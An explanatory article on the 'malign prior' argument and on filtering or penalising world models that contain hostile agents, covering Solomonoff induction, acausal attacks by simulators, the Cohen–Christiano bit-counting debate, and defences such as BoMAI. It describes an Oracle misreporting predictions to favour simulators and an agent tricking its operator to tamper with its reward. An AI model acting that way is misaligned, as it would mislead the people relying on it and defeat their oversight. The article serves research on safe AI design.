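# Filtering an AI's world models by the agents they contain

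## World models, priors and what a filter removes

Filtering world models is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that learn by weighing many descriptions of the world. Some of these descriptions may contain agents, some of which could have reason to mislead the AI. The safeguard examines the agents in each description and deletes, or gives less weight to, descriptions whose agents look hostile. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), proposed a version in 2022 in a protocol called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). The proposal draws on an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that an ideal learner that prefers simple descriptions could come to trust ones that hostile agents control.

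### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis, or world model, is a complete description of how the AI's observations arise. It is complete in the sense that it gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations, so its predictions can always be scored against what the AI observes. One example is the laws of physics plus the position of the AI's camera. Another is a description of a different universe in which a computer feeds the camera invented pictures.

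Before any data arrive, the AI gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$. The weights add up to 1, and together they form the prior. When the AI has observed a sequence $x$, it revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w_\nu(x)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to $x$, and the revised weights form the posterior. The sum $\xi$ is the mixture. The AI predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, each in proportion to its posterior weight.

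Updating on data multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that data. If those probabilities are equal, the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

Take an AI with just three hypotheses:

- T is the ordinary world. Its prior weight is 0.2.
- S gives every observation the same probability as T until some critical moment. In S, however, a hostile agent computes the observations and will change them at that moment. Its prior weight is 0.3.
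- B is a poor model that treats each observation as a coin toss. Its prior weight is 0.5.

The large weight on S is an assumption, but *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, following Christiano, gives reasons to expect a similar weighting from a prior that favours simplicity.

Suppose the AI then makes 20 observations, each with a probability of 0.8 under T and S and 0.5 under B. The whole run has a probability of $0.8^{20}$, about 0.0115, under T and S, and $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, under B. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.00231 for T, 0.00346 for S and 0.0000005 for B. Dividing each by their sum gives the last row below.

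| Observations so far | Weight of T | Weight of S | Weight of B | Mixture's probability for the next such observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.80 |

The AI has learned a good deal. B began with half the weight and now has almost none, and the mixture predicts as well as T does. This run of observations is more regular than T predicts. If each observation had two possible outcomes, under T the likelier one would occur 16 times in 20 on average, and after a run with that split B would still have about 2% of the weight. The ratio of T to S would still be two to three, because every observation before the critical moment multiplies both weights by the same number. A thousand more observations before that moment would not change the ratio. Experiments would not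 change it either, provided that S also matches T in how the world responds to the AI's actions.

### How much the mixture can lose

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. Over a sequence the losses add up to $-\ln$ of the probability given to the whole sequence. Suppose that $\mu$ is the true hypothesis and that it is on the AI's list. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w_\mu\mu(x)$, so $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms,

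$$-\ln\xi(x)-\bigl(-\ln\mu(x)\bigr)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The left side is the excess loss, meaning the AI's loss minus that of a predictor that used the true hypothesis from the start. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the inequality holds on every finite sequence and for every hypothesis on the list, true or not. Averaging it over the sequences that $\mu$ generates shows that the mixture's total expected excess log loss is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, however long the sequence runs. Hutter (2007) uses this standard bound throughout *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*.

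A finite total over an endless sequence forces the errors to die away, and Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1. Hutter also gives a sharper form of the bound, from which one can work out a figure for the example. If T is true, there is at least a 90% chance that the gap between the mixture's prediction and T's will exceed 0.1 on no more than 62 occasions, ever. (The gap here is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for incompatible ones.)

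The bound does not restrict when those errors come, and for a hypothesis like S the whole difficulty is their timing. If T is true, the AI's total loss can exceed T's by at most $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. Over the 20 observations the mixture loses 5.16 and T loses 4.46, an excess of 0.69 that is nearly all due to B, so 0.92 remains. Suppose that S gives zero probability to what actually happens at the critical moment. The mixture then gives that event only 0.40 of the probability that T gives it, which adds $\ln(1/0.40)$ to the excess. That is 0.92, exactly the amount remaining, so the bound allows this bad prediction even after a long run of good ones.

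Log loss also does not measure how much depends on a prediction. An error of 0.92 is trivial in a weather forecast but may be ruinous if the AI stakes everything on that one prediction. The guarantees are also weaker for an AI that acts on its mixture. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its mixture. The paper constructs a prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight but puts a very high probability on permanent zero reward if the agent ever departs from a certain policy. The agent follows the policy as long as its expected reward does not get too close to zero, so it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. A pure predictor cannot get stuck in this way, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts.

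No existing system computes a mixture over all hypotheses, but training can approximate one. If the training sequences come from environments drawn according to the prior, the network with the lowest possible average log loss predicts exactly as the mixture does. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyzed networks that fall short of that optimum by a small amount $\eta$. Averaged over environments, the extra prediction error is of order $\eta$. In a single environment of weight $w$ it can be as large as order $\eta/w$, and they prove that no better guarantee is possible. The factor $1/w$ is five for T, which has a weight of 0.2, and about a billion for an environment of weight $2^{-30}$. An approximate learner can therefore predict well on average but badly in an environment to which its prior gave little weight.

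### The simplicity prior

The prior weights in the example came from nowhere. Ray Solomonoff's proposal of 1964 was to derive them from simplicity. Fix a universal programming language and let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. The Solomonoff prior, in the form that Hutter uses, is

$$w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis with a description ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. The list now contains every computable hypothesis, and the error bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit of the true world's description. Hutter argues that any other prior that a short program can specify lowers this bound by at most a constant.

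Hutter traces the prior to two old maxims. Occam's razor is to prefer simple explanations, and Epicurus' principle is to "discard no hypothesis consistent with the observations" (*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, 2026).

Sterkenburg doubts that the Occam half contributes much. Convergence follows from the inequality $\xi(x)\ge w_\mu\mu(x)$, and any positive weight on the truth is enough, whether or not the weights track simplicity. Description lengths also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language shifts them by at most a constant, but for a given sequence that constant can be arbitrarily large. Finally, the ideal predictor is not computable, so actual machines can only run approximations. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing as each next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one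 half.

Sterkenburg's point about Occam's razor is encouraging for a designer who wants to change the prior. Convergence doesn't depend on simplicity weights, so the designer can replace them with any others that keep a positive weight on the truth. The total excess log loss is then at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, where $w_\mu$ is the new weight on the truth.

### The grain of truth

A prior that gives the true hypothesis a weight above zero is said to contain a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the phrase in game theory in 1993, for players who learn to predict one another. In machine learning, the usual term is realizability.

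Even without a grain of truth, the inequality for excess loss holds against every hypothesis on the list, so the mixture does nearly as well as the best of them. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists several things that can still go wrong. The posterior may oscillate forever, and estimates of even a simple quantity such as an average may be arbitrarily bad. The AI's probabilities may also be miscalibrated, so events to which it gives 80% need not happen 80% of the time.

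The condition is harder to meet when the world contains agents. If an agent in the true world predicts what the AI will do, then a complete description of that world includes a prediction of the AI, which is itself reasoning about such descriptions. An ordinary list of computable hypotheses can't accommodate this self-reference, because the mixture over the list is not computable and so is not on the list. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would produce a contradiction. They use it to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies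 in the class the others are using.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the same device to pure prediction and obtains a mixture that belongs to its own list of hypotheses. The list also contains every hypothesis that a program can construct from the mixture's forecasts, such as one that copies them except at a few chosen moments. S is built in nearly this way. The familiar bound also covers these hypotheses, in terms of the length of the program that makes the changes. So a hypothesis that tracks the AI's expectations and then departs from them need not have a small weight if the departure is easy to describe.

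### Filters and penalties

A designer who distrusts some hypotheses because of the agents they contain can act on the weights directly. Let $F$ be the set of flagged hypotheses and $w(F)$ their total weight. A filter sets the weight of everything in $F$ to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1:

$$w'_\nu=0\ \text{ for }\nu\in F,\qquad w'_\nu=\frac{w_\nu}{1-w(F)}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

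A penalty multiplies the flagged weights by some factor $\lambda$ between zero and one before rescaling:

$$w'_\nu=\frac{\lambda\,w_\nu}{Z}\ \text{ for }\nu\in F,\qquad w'_\nu=\frac{w_\nu}{Z}\ \text{ otherwise,}\qquad Z=1-(1-\lambda)\,w(F).$$

Neither a filter nor a penalty changes the relative weights of the unflagged hypotheses. The designer can apply either one before or after the data come in and get the same result, because Bayes' rule and the filter or penalty each multiply a hypothesis's weight by a number, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The timing is irrelevant only if the flag depends on what the hypothesis contains and not on what the AI has seen.

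However small the designer makes $\lambda$, a penalty never turns into a filter, because evidence can raise any positive weight but not a weight of zero. Hutter illustrates this with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Suppose a statistician spreads the prior evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1, so that the single value 1 has prior probability zero. After seeing a million black ravens and no others, the statistician is nearly certain that more than 99.9% of ravens are black, but the posterior probability that all of them are is still zero. A designer who uses a filter deliberately puts every deleted hypothesis in this position. A penalized hypothesis keeps some weight, and can regain what it lost if it predicts well where its rivals predict badly.

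A filter also violates Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the observations. S fits everything the AI has observed exactly as well as T does, and after 20 observations it is the most likely hypothesis on the list, at 60%. The evidence so far gives no reason to prefer T, so any justification for deleting S has to come from what S contains. Deleting S removes a source of error at the critical moment if T is the real world, but it removes the AI's grain of truth if S is. The question is whether the designer may remove S, and what would be lost by doing so.

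## The argument that simple priors favour worlds run by hostile agents, 2016 to 2026

A malign hypothesis predicts well until an agent inside it gains by making it predict something else. S, in which a hostile agent computes the AI's observations, is one such hypothesis. In the example above, S started with a weight of 0.3 and T, the ordinary world, with 0.2. Under the simplicity prior, this means that S has a description about 0.6 bits shorter than T's. The danger therefore depends on whether a world run by hostile agents can have a shorter description than the real one. In 2016 Christiano argued that it can.

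### From simple physics to a false prediction

Mark Xu expanded Christiano's argument in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Its steps are these:

1. The Solomonoff prior ignores how long a program takes to run. It therefore gives substantial weight to short programs that compute a whole universe for as long as life needs to evolve.
2. Some of these universes produce intelligent agents with goals, who gradually gain control of more and more of their surroundings.
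3. The agents study their physics and find that it is simple. They conclude that predictors in other universes may give theirs a high weight, in which case their own behaviour affects what those predictors expect.
4. They work out which predictors use such a prior, which decisions depend on it, and what data each predictor will have seen by then.
5. They choose a feature of their universe that a short program could read, such as the state of one location at regular intervals, and make it spell out the data of one of those predictors.
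6. The program that runs their universe and reads this feature now matches the predictor's data, so it keeps its weight. When an important decision arrives, the agents change the output to something that leads the predictor to act in their favour.

Alignment researchers call this an acausal attack. The agents never touch the AI physically and can steer it only because its hypotheses contain them.

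The shortest description of a camera feed could involve describing another universe. Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which a programmer has to type every character of code ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to type each character of that command ten times and put the rest of the program in quotation marks. A simple universe whose inhabitants compute the camera feed could be a similar shortcut.

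The program contains physical laws, a starting state and a rule for reading the output. It does not have to mention deception, because the agents themselves decide when to lie. Xu concludes that the switch to false predictions adds nothing to the program's length, though others dispute that a program can produce agents without being longer.

In 2021 Christiano retold the story from the agents' side, in comments on Michael Cohen's *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In this version, our descendants discover that their physics is equivalent to a Turing machine (a minimal model of a computer) with only 22 internal states. From simulating other civilisations, they know that perhaps one in a million defines simplicity by Turing machines. The discovery suggests that they may exist only in the reasoning of such a civilisation. They devote a tiny fraction of their resources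 to exploiting this, which still amounts to a billion billion years of effort. They arrange star-sized clumps of matter into patterns, control the details of unprecedented high-energy collisions and build vast numbers of cameras. They do so because a short program might read any of these, but they never find out whether any of it worked.

Such an effort could take few resources. If the civilisation has only a 1% chance of making the attempt, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. In Christiano's example, a malign hypothesis starts out 1,000 times as likely as the intended one, so it has 99.9% of the weight between them. Halving the chance of an attack reduces that share only to 99.8%.

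Christiano has in mind an AI that reasons abstractly about the programs in the prior, without anyone having to run them, much as a mathematician reasons about an infinite set. The AI's conclusions would then depend on what such civilisations would choose to do. A civilisation has a reason to act only if it counts that dependence as influence, and Christiano expects many people to disagree at this point. He grants that the argument fails if no civilisation thinks this way.

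### Counting the bits

Whether S outweighs T depends on what each description has to contain. T's description needs $p$ bits for the physics and starting conditions of our universe, and $\ell$ bits for a rule that finds the AI's camera in that universe and reads off its data.

S's description can leave out our physics and the camera's position, because the simulators work these out for themselves. It needs:

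- $a$ bits for the physics and starting conditions of the simulators' universe;
- $c$ bits for a rule that reads an output they control;
- $d$ bits for their decision to attack, where a probability of one in 1,024 counts as ten bits;
- $\log_2 N$ bits to single out this AI, if they pick one of $N$ targets at random.

The ratio of the two weights is then roughly

$$\log_2\frac{w_S}{w_T}\approx(p+\ell)-(a+c+d+\log_2 N).$$

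Christiano expects this to be positive, mainly because $\ell$ is large. The laws of physics contain no description of cameras. If our physics were Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, the data on a hard drive would be a random-looking arrangement of moving cells, and a program would need many extra instructions to read it. The simulators can build whatever is easiest to read, which keeps $c$ small.

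The simulators also save bits by considering only predictors whose decisions matter to them, whereas a rule that locates a camera has to distinguish it from every other place the data could come from. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update. Xu guesses that the simulators would care about between one universe in a million and one in a billion and, within those, one decision in a thousand, which would save them 30 to 40 bits.

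Xu also estimates the length of the simulators' program. The shortest known program for the Game of Life takes about 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a rule for reading one cell at long intervals might take 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Observations that identify an important decision made with such a prior would contain at least a megabyte.

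This comparison favours the simulators, because Xu's 16 bytes cover $a$ and $c$ but not $d$ or $\log_2 N$, and S has to reproduce the same megabyte of observations as T. The estimate supports the claim that a universe with life in it has a short description, but it doesn't settle which of the two totals is smaller.

Wei Dai's argument, quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), avoids most of these estimates by assuming that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours. The simulators have colonised it and run a trillion physical copies of our planet. Specifying its starting conditions should take about as many bits as specifying ours, and pointing to any one copy should take about as many as pointing to the real planet. Each copy then has about the same weight as the real planet, and together they outweigh it by a trillion to one, or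 40 bits. The weights of all the pointers within one universe can add up to at most 1, so this works only if a pointer to the real planet takes at least 40 bits, which is a modest requirement for a single planet in a universe. Wei Dai also explicitly assumes that civilisations like ours fairly often go on to run such simulations, which is more doubtful.

### The same data without the simulators

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reject the claim that simulators need few bits to specify the camera's location. They argue that the simulators must pick the right world and then the right place within it, and that their chance of doing so is as small as the complexity of the location implies. Christiano answered in the 2021 exchange that the simulators look through the worlds they simulate, find the predictors whose decisions matter and copy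 their data. The number of bits needed is then the logarithm of the number of targets, however difficult it would be for a simple program to read the hard drive.

Cohen and Hutter also reply that, even if Christiano is right about that, a program could draw directly from whatever distribution the simulators draw their targets from. Under this hypothesis, D, the data come from some important and exploitable decision-maker, with no simulators involved. The anthropic update saves D as many bits as it saves S, and D never switches to false predictions. Singling out this AI takes the same number of bits in D and S, so those bits cancel. The comparison then depends on whether it takes fewer bits to define "important decision-maker" or to describe a universe whose inhabitants will look for one.

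Cohen gave numerical estimates for this in 2021. Cohen thought each estimate had a 50% chance of falling within its range after another hour of thought.

| What the description has to supply | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| S: intelligent agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| S: their universe has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| S: they guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
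| S: they decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| S: they later insert a false prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| **S in total** | **96** | |
| **D: a program samples important data directly** | **30** | **18–100** |

On the best guesses, D outweighs S by 66 bits, a factor of nearly $10^{20}$. If so, a filter that deleted S would barely change the AI's predictions.

The largest item, 40 bits for controlling the output, comes from another of Cohen's objections. A Turing machine has separate rules for computing and for writing its output, and the inhabitants of the computed universe cannot observe the rules for writing. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple machine that writes a 0. Cohen argues that the inhabitants can therefore only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano replies that swapping 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the rule that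 reads the real camera, so the ratio does not change. The simulators can also prepare many outputs at once. Where they guess wrong, the resulting program fails to match the data and is eliminated, but this does not affect the programs for which they guessed right.

The five bits for a false prediction are there because Cohen thinks that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do it to survive. They would believe that their universe stops running once its output contains an error, so they would expect a false prediction to kill them.

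Christiano also objected to how the table divides up the bits. A program could scan many possible worlds for some pattern that agents would create deliberately, as a beacon, and read its output from there. This would replace the first three items, and Christiano finds it hard to imagine that "an important predictor" is easier to define than every such pattern. Cohen agreed that the change saves many bits, and tentatively put the two kinds of scan within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The last two items for S add 20 bits, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million attempts the attack. Christiano called that fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible.

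With these changes, Cohen's figures put D ahead by at most about 35 bits, about half the original gap. Christiano still thought that S wins easily. An error of 20 bits changes the ratio by a factor of a million, and several ranges in the table are wider than 20 bits. The exchange shows what needs to be calculated, but neither side has done the calculation.

### Can the simulators know whom they are attacking?

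The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so simulators in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it. This seems to rule out step 4. At best, the simulators can simulate someone who uses a computable approximation, which may behave differently from the ideal prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that ideal Solomonoff priors based on different programming languages come to agree as data accumulate, but their computable approximations need not.

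Sceptics of the malign prior argument add two objections. First, a practical approximation of the ideal prior would favour programs that run quickly, and programs that compute whole universes are extremely slow. The simulators might therefore influence only the ideal prior, which nobody they can study uses, and not the priors that people do use. Second, if the simulators run a copy of the predictor, and the predictor runs a copy of their universe, that inner copy always lags behind the original. By the time the inner copy reached the output that the simulators hoped to control, that output would be in their own past.

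The usual reply is that the simulators don't need an exact copy of the predictor. An adviser can guess what will win a government's trust without building a copy of it. The self-reference need not be a contradiction either. Kusum's 2026 construction, described above, places a mixture on its own list of hypotheses, although it relies on a hypothetical oracle. Neither point proves that agents in a computable universe could learn enough about a particular predictor to deceive it at the right moment.

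Two commenters on Wyeth's post discuss limiting the length and running time of the programs. A uniform prior over all programs within fixed limits is computable, and it keeps an error bound like the ideal prior's, relative to any of those programs. But a realistic time limit usually excludes our own universe, which takes a very long time to compute. The learner then has no exact version of either T or S and has to rely on shortcuts. One commenter worries that the shortcut it finds might be a predictor with goals of its own.

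Kosoy thinks the focus on Solomonoff induction is misleading. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that any powerful AI is vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations, and it can reason well about which universes produce which civilisations. Kosoy calls an agent that meets the second condition cartesian. Each of a cartesian agent's hypotheses needs bridge rules, which connect the physics of a world to what the agent sees. Malign hypotheses have an advantage because their bridge rules can be shorter. In the notation above, $c$ is smaller than $\ell$. An AI with only rough estimates of these lengths could still conclude that it was probably in a simulation. Kosoy offers this as an informal picture and leaves the formal analysis for later work.

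### Rival simulators

Many civilisations with different goals might attempt such attacks. If equal numbers wanted to push a decision in opposite directions, their efforts would cancel out, and they might foresee this and not try. Xu gives two replies. First, weight falls exponentially with description length, so a single simple universe may hold most of the influence over any given decision. Second, if 100 universes had equal influence, each could attack with a probability of 1% and expect to gain a hundredth of the resources at stake, which may be worth the effort if those resources are vast enough.

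The civilisations might also agree to push for a compromise. Wyeth doubts this would be easy. Each civilisation would have to reason about others that are reasoning about it, and none has an oracle for the prior they are all trying to influence.

Even if the simulators' attempts to influence the AI cancelled out, so that none steered it in a particular direction, the malign hypotheses would keep their combined weight. The AI would still expect events to depart from their ordinary course at the critical moment, and its predictions would be wrong.

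### Is the AI simply right?

If simulations of important decision-makers really do far outnumber the originals, an AI that gives most of its weight to S might be reasoning correctly, and people in its position should believe the same. Wyeth used to consider this a decisive objection to calling the prior malign.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, accepts the reasoning about simulations but argues that the danger has a different source. In Matolcsi's story, humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity asks the Oracle whether humanity's president, looking back in ten years, will approve of having gone to war or of having given in. The ordinary evidence favours war. But simulating an Oracle for a few moments takes little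 compute, and other civilisations might run millions of such simulations for every real case, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also estimates that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore expects to see the president approve if humanity gives in, and reports that prediction.

The story relies on the number of simulations instead of the short programs in Christiano's version, so it doesn't depend on description lengths. Matolcsi sees the Solomonoff prior only as a way to weigh observers in an infinite universe, where one can't simply count them. It also doesn't matter that the prior is uncomputable, because the simulators can live in a universe like ours and the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses. If Matolcsi is right, replacing the simplicity prior would not remove the problem as long as the new prior still gave simulations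 substantial weight.

Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. The first is to overlook that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence. A farmer whose land is about to change hands protests that nobody who only wanted to influence the Oracle would simulate a farmer's life in such detail. The farmer has good reason to think so, but the Oracle has heard only one sentence from the farmer, which a simulation could easily produce. The second mistake is to ask for probabilities at all. The decision matters far more if the world is real, because large parts of a universe then depend on it, so Matolcsi would weigh each possibility by how much is at stake in it. This raises the question, left for later, of when an AI may ignore a simulation that actually exists.

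In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Wyeth called its argument the correct generalisation of the malign prior argument, but doubted that such considerations apply to people, oracles or Solomonoff induction. Wyeth added that the original version was no stronger than Matolcsi's, because nobody had made its appeals to description length mathematically rigorous.

### Wyeth's partial change of mind

In April 2025 Wyeth partly changed position after conversations at a conference with Kosoy, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth had come to see that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer. Its hypotheses describe how a stream of data arises without specifying that the stream reaches a predictor, so under the prior the data could just as well come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust.

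A person would not be surprised to learn that a predictor's data come from a sensor attached to a computer, because anything that draws conclusions about our universe is part of it. Solomonoff induction, however, needs extra bits to specify this. T's description must say that the data come from a robot's sensor on an inhabited planet, whereas S already implies most of this because its simulators are interested only in decision-makers. The AI can therefore give S more weight than a person with the same evidence would. Wyeth regards this as a mistake in the prior that an attacker might exploit.

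Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design. The argument is that one is unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself. Most people would not accept this argument, but Solomonoff induction might give it more credence than they do.

The opening is useful only if it saves more bits on the predictor than are needed to describe the simulators' physics. Wyeth could not tell whether it does, but thinks the saving can't be much larger than the number of bits the physics needs. This is because intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so a program that has already described that universe needs few additional bits to define "intelligence".

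Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligence has to evolve there rather than be written into the program. A program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to find the real AI directly, much as D does. Evolution also has to be fairly quick, because a rule that starts reading at a very late time may need a long description, a problem Wyeth credits to Demski. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The simulators need a lot of computing power and have to care very much about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error. The AI's own world should be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will have to run far more simulations to include it. The AI also has to be able to reason about the simulators, who may be too complex for it to predict.

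The simulators' task also gets harder over time. If they run many simulations that depart from ordinary physics at different moments, a description of any one simulation must also specify when it departs. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, so moments that are easy to specify become rarer as history goes on. Wyeth infers that the AI should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. This might still take many years, and the AI might be most suspicious around important decisions.

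Wei Dai had suggested a way round this. The simulators could stop each simulation soon after they interfere with it and use the hardware to start a new one from the AI's latest undisturbed state, so that the simulations never lose weight relative to the real world. That could sustain the suspicion for a long time, but not for ever. The hypotheses in which the simulators interfere at some moment have a finite total weight. Each one drops out if its moment passes without interference, so the weight left for later moments must eventually shrink towards zero, while T is never ruled out.

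Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the malign prior argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks it is possible but not likely that the argument holds for the advanced AI systems people will end up creating. Matolcsi doubts that the argument matters in the real world, at least in the medium term. Wyeth's post is the most recent of the ten listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong that Demski last edited in February 2026.

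## Defences that do not look for agents, 2019 to 2026

Malign hypotheses endanger an AI only if their weight stays comparable to that of the true world and the AI acts on their predictions. A designer can try to prevent either without examining the agents in any hypothesis. One approach changes the prior so that S (the world run by hostile agents) starts with less weight relative to T (the ordinary world). The other keeps both hypotheses and makes the AI ask for help or refrain from acting when plausible hypotheses disagree.

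### A boxed agent with a penalty on memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's rewards, and it cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then those rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them.

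This reasoning assumes that BoMAI has the right idea of where rewards come from. One world model could define the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number held in a certain memory cell in the computer. Like T and S, the two models fit the data equally well so far, provided nobody has tampered with the cell, but they differ on one event that matters. Under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside the room that later overwrites the cell.

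BoMAI's definition of a benign world model is causal and does not mention agents or their intentions. A model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world, whatever actions BoMAI takes. That feature must not depend on anything in the outside world that the current episode's actions have influenced. The number that the operator types qualifies as such a feature, but the later contents of the memory cell do not.

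The prior in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) penalises memory to favour benign models. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. The other, which it uses during an episode, has $\ell$ cells, and the hypothesis's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$ for some $\beta$ between zero and one. With $\beta=0.01$, a model that needs ten more cells than another has a prior weight $10^{20}$ times smaller. A model of the room alone should need fewer cells than a model of the room and its surroundings, because the machine can compute what happened outside after the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter note that earlier priors of this kind limited running time, whereas their result needs a limit on memory.

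The main theorem, called eventual benignity, needs a grain of truth and a further condition, the Space Requirements Assumption. This says that any model that is not benign, but is accurate enough about the consequences of BoMAI's actual behaviour, uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model. With probability 1, this model is eventually accurate about the consequences of what BoMAI does.
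2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the chance that the most probable model keeps using more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

The probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards therefore approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The evidence for the assumption is modest. Cohen and colleagues looked at agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, and found that agents for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a sign that the assumption is testable, but it does not show that every dangerous model needs extra memory.

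The theorem also gives little protection against S. Its measure of accuracy counts all future errors, so a hypothesis that will make a serious false prediction does not count as accurate until it has made that error. S eventually drops out because of its error, but its simulators need to succeed only once. The theorem gives no bound on when BoMAI's models become benign, and a small $\beta$ may delay this. The penalty also applies to the true model. Even for a learner that averages over all hypotheses, each cell that the true model needs adds about $\ln(1/\beta)$, or 4.6 when $\beta=0.01$, to the bound on total excess loss.

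### Physics by simplicity, cameras by ease of computation

In 2021 Kosoy sketched a prior aimed at the main advantage of S, its shorter bridge rule (the part of a hypothesis that connects the physics to what the AI sees). Kosoy's prior draws a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior. This represents the physics, which should be simple to describe but may be very slow to compute.
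2. Draw a whole number $n$ from a distribution with a very long tail, such as one proportional to $n^{-1-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ just above zero.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with $n$ states. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which state it is in.
4. Feed the output of the physics into the automaton. What comes out is the AI's data.

The automaton serves as the bridge rule. It is easy to run but may have a very long description. With $\gamma=0.01$, it has more than ten billion states about 79% of the time. Kosoy's idea is that every hypothesis is now allowed a long bridge rule, so S gains nothing from a short one. The new prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor, but Kosoy points out that malign hypotheses also have only a constant-factor advantage.

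Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a loophole. The physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible computation, and the bridge rule could pick out one of them within its generous allowance. Kosoy replied that using the allowance this way makes the hypothesis much less likely. To pick out a program of $n$ bits, the automaton needs roughly $n$ particular states, and a random automaton with $m$ states contains them with probability about $m^{-n}$. For $n=100$ and $m=1{,}000$, that is $10^{-300}$, whereas the same program drawn directly as physics would have a weight of about $10^{-30}$.

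This closes the loophole but raises a doubt about the proposal, because the same calculation seems to apply to the automaton that reads the real camera. If that automaton needs many particular states, while the simulators can arrange an output that a few states can read, S still has the advantage. Kosoy expected to be able to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions under this prior as $\gamma$ approaches zero. To prove this, one would have to show why the difference between the two automata does not matter.

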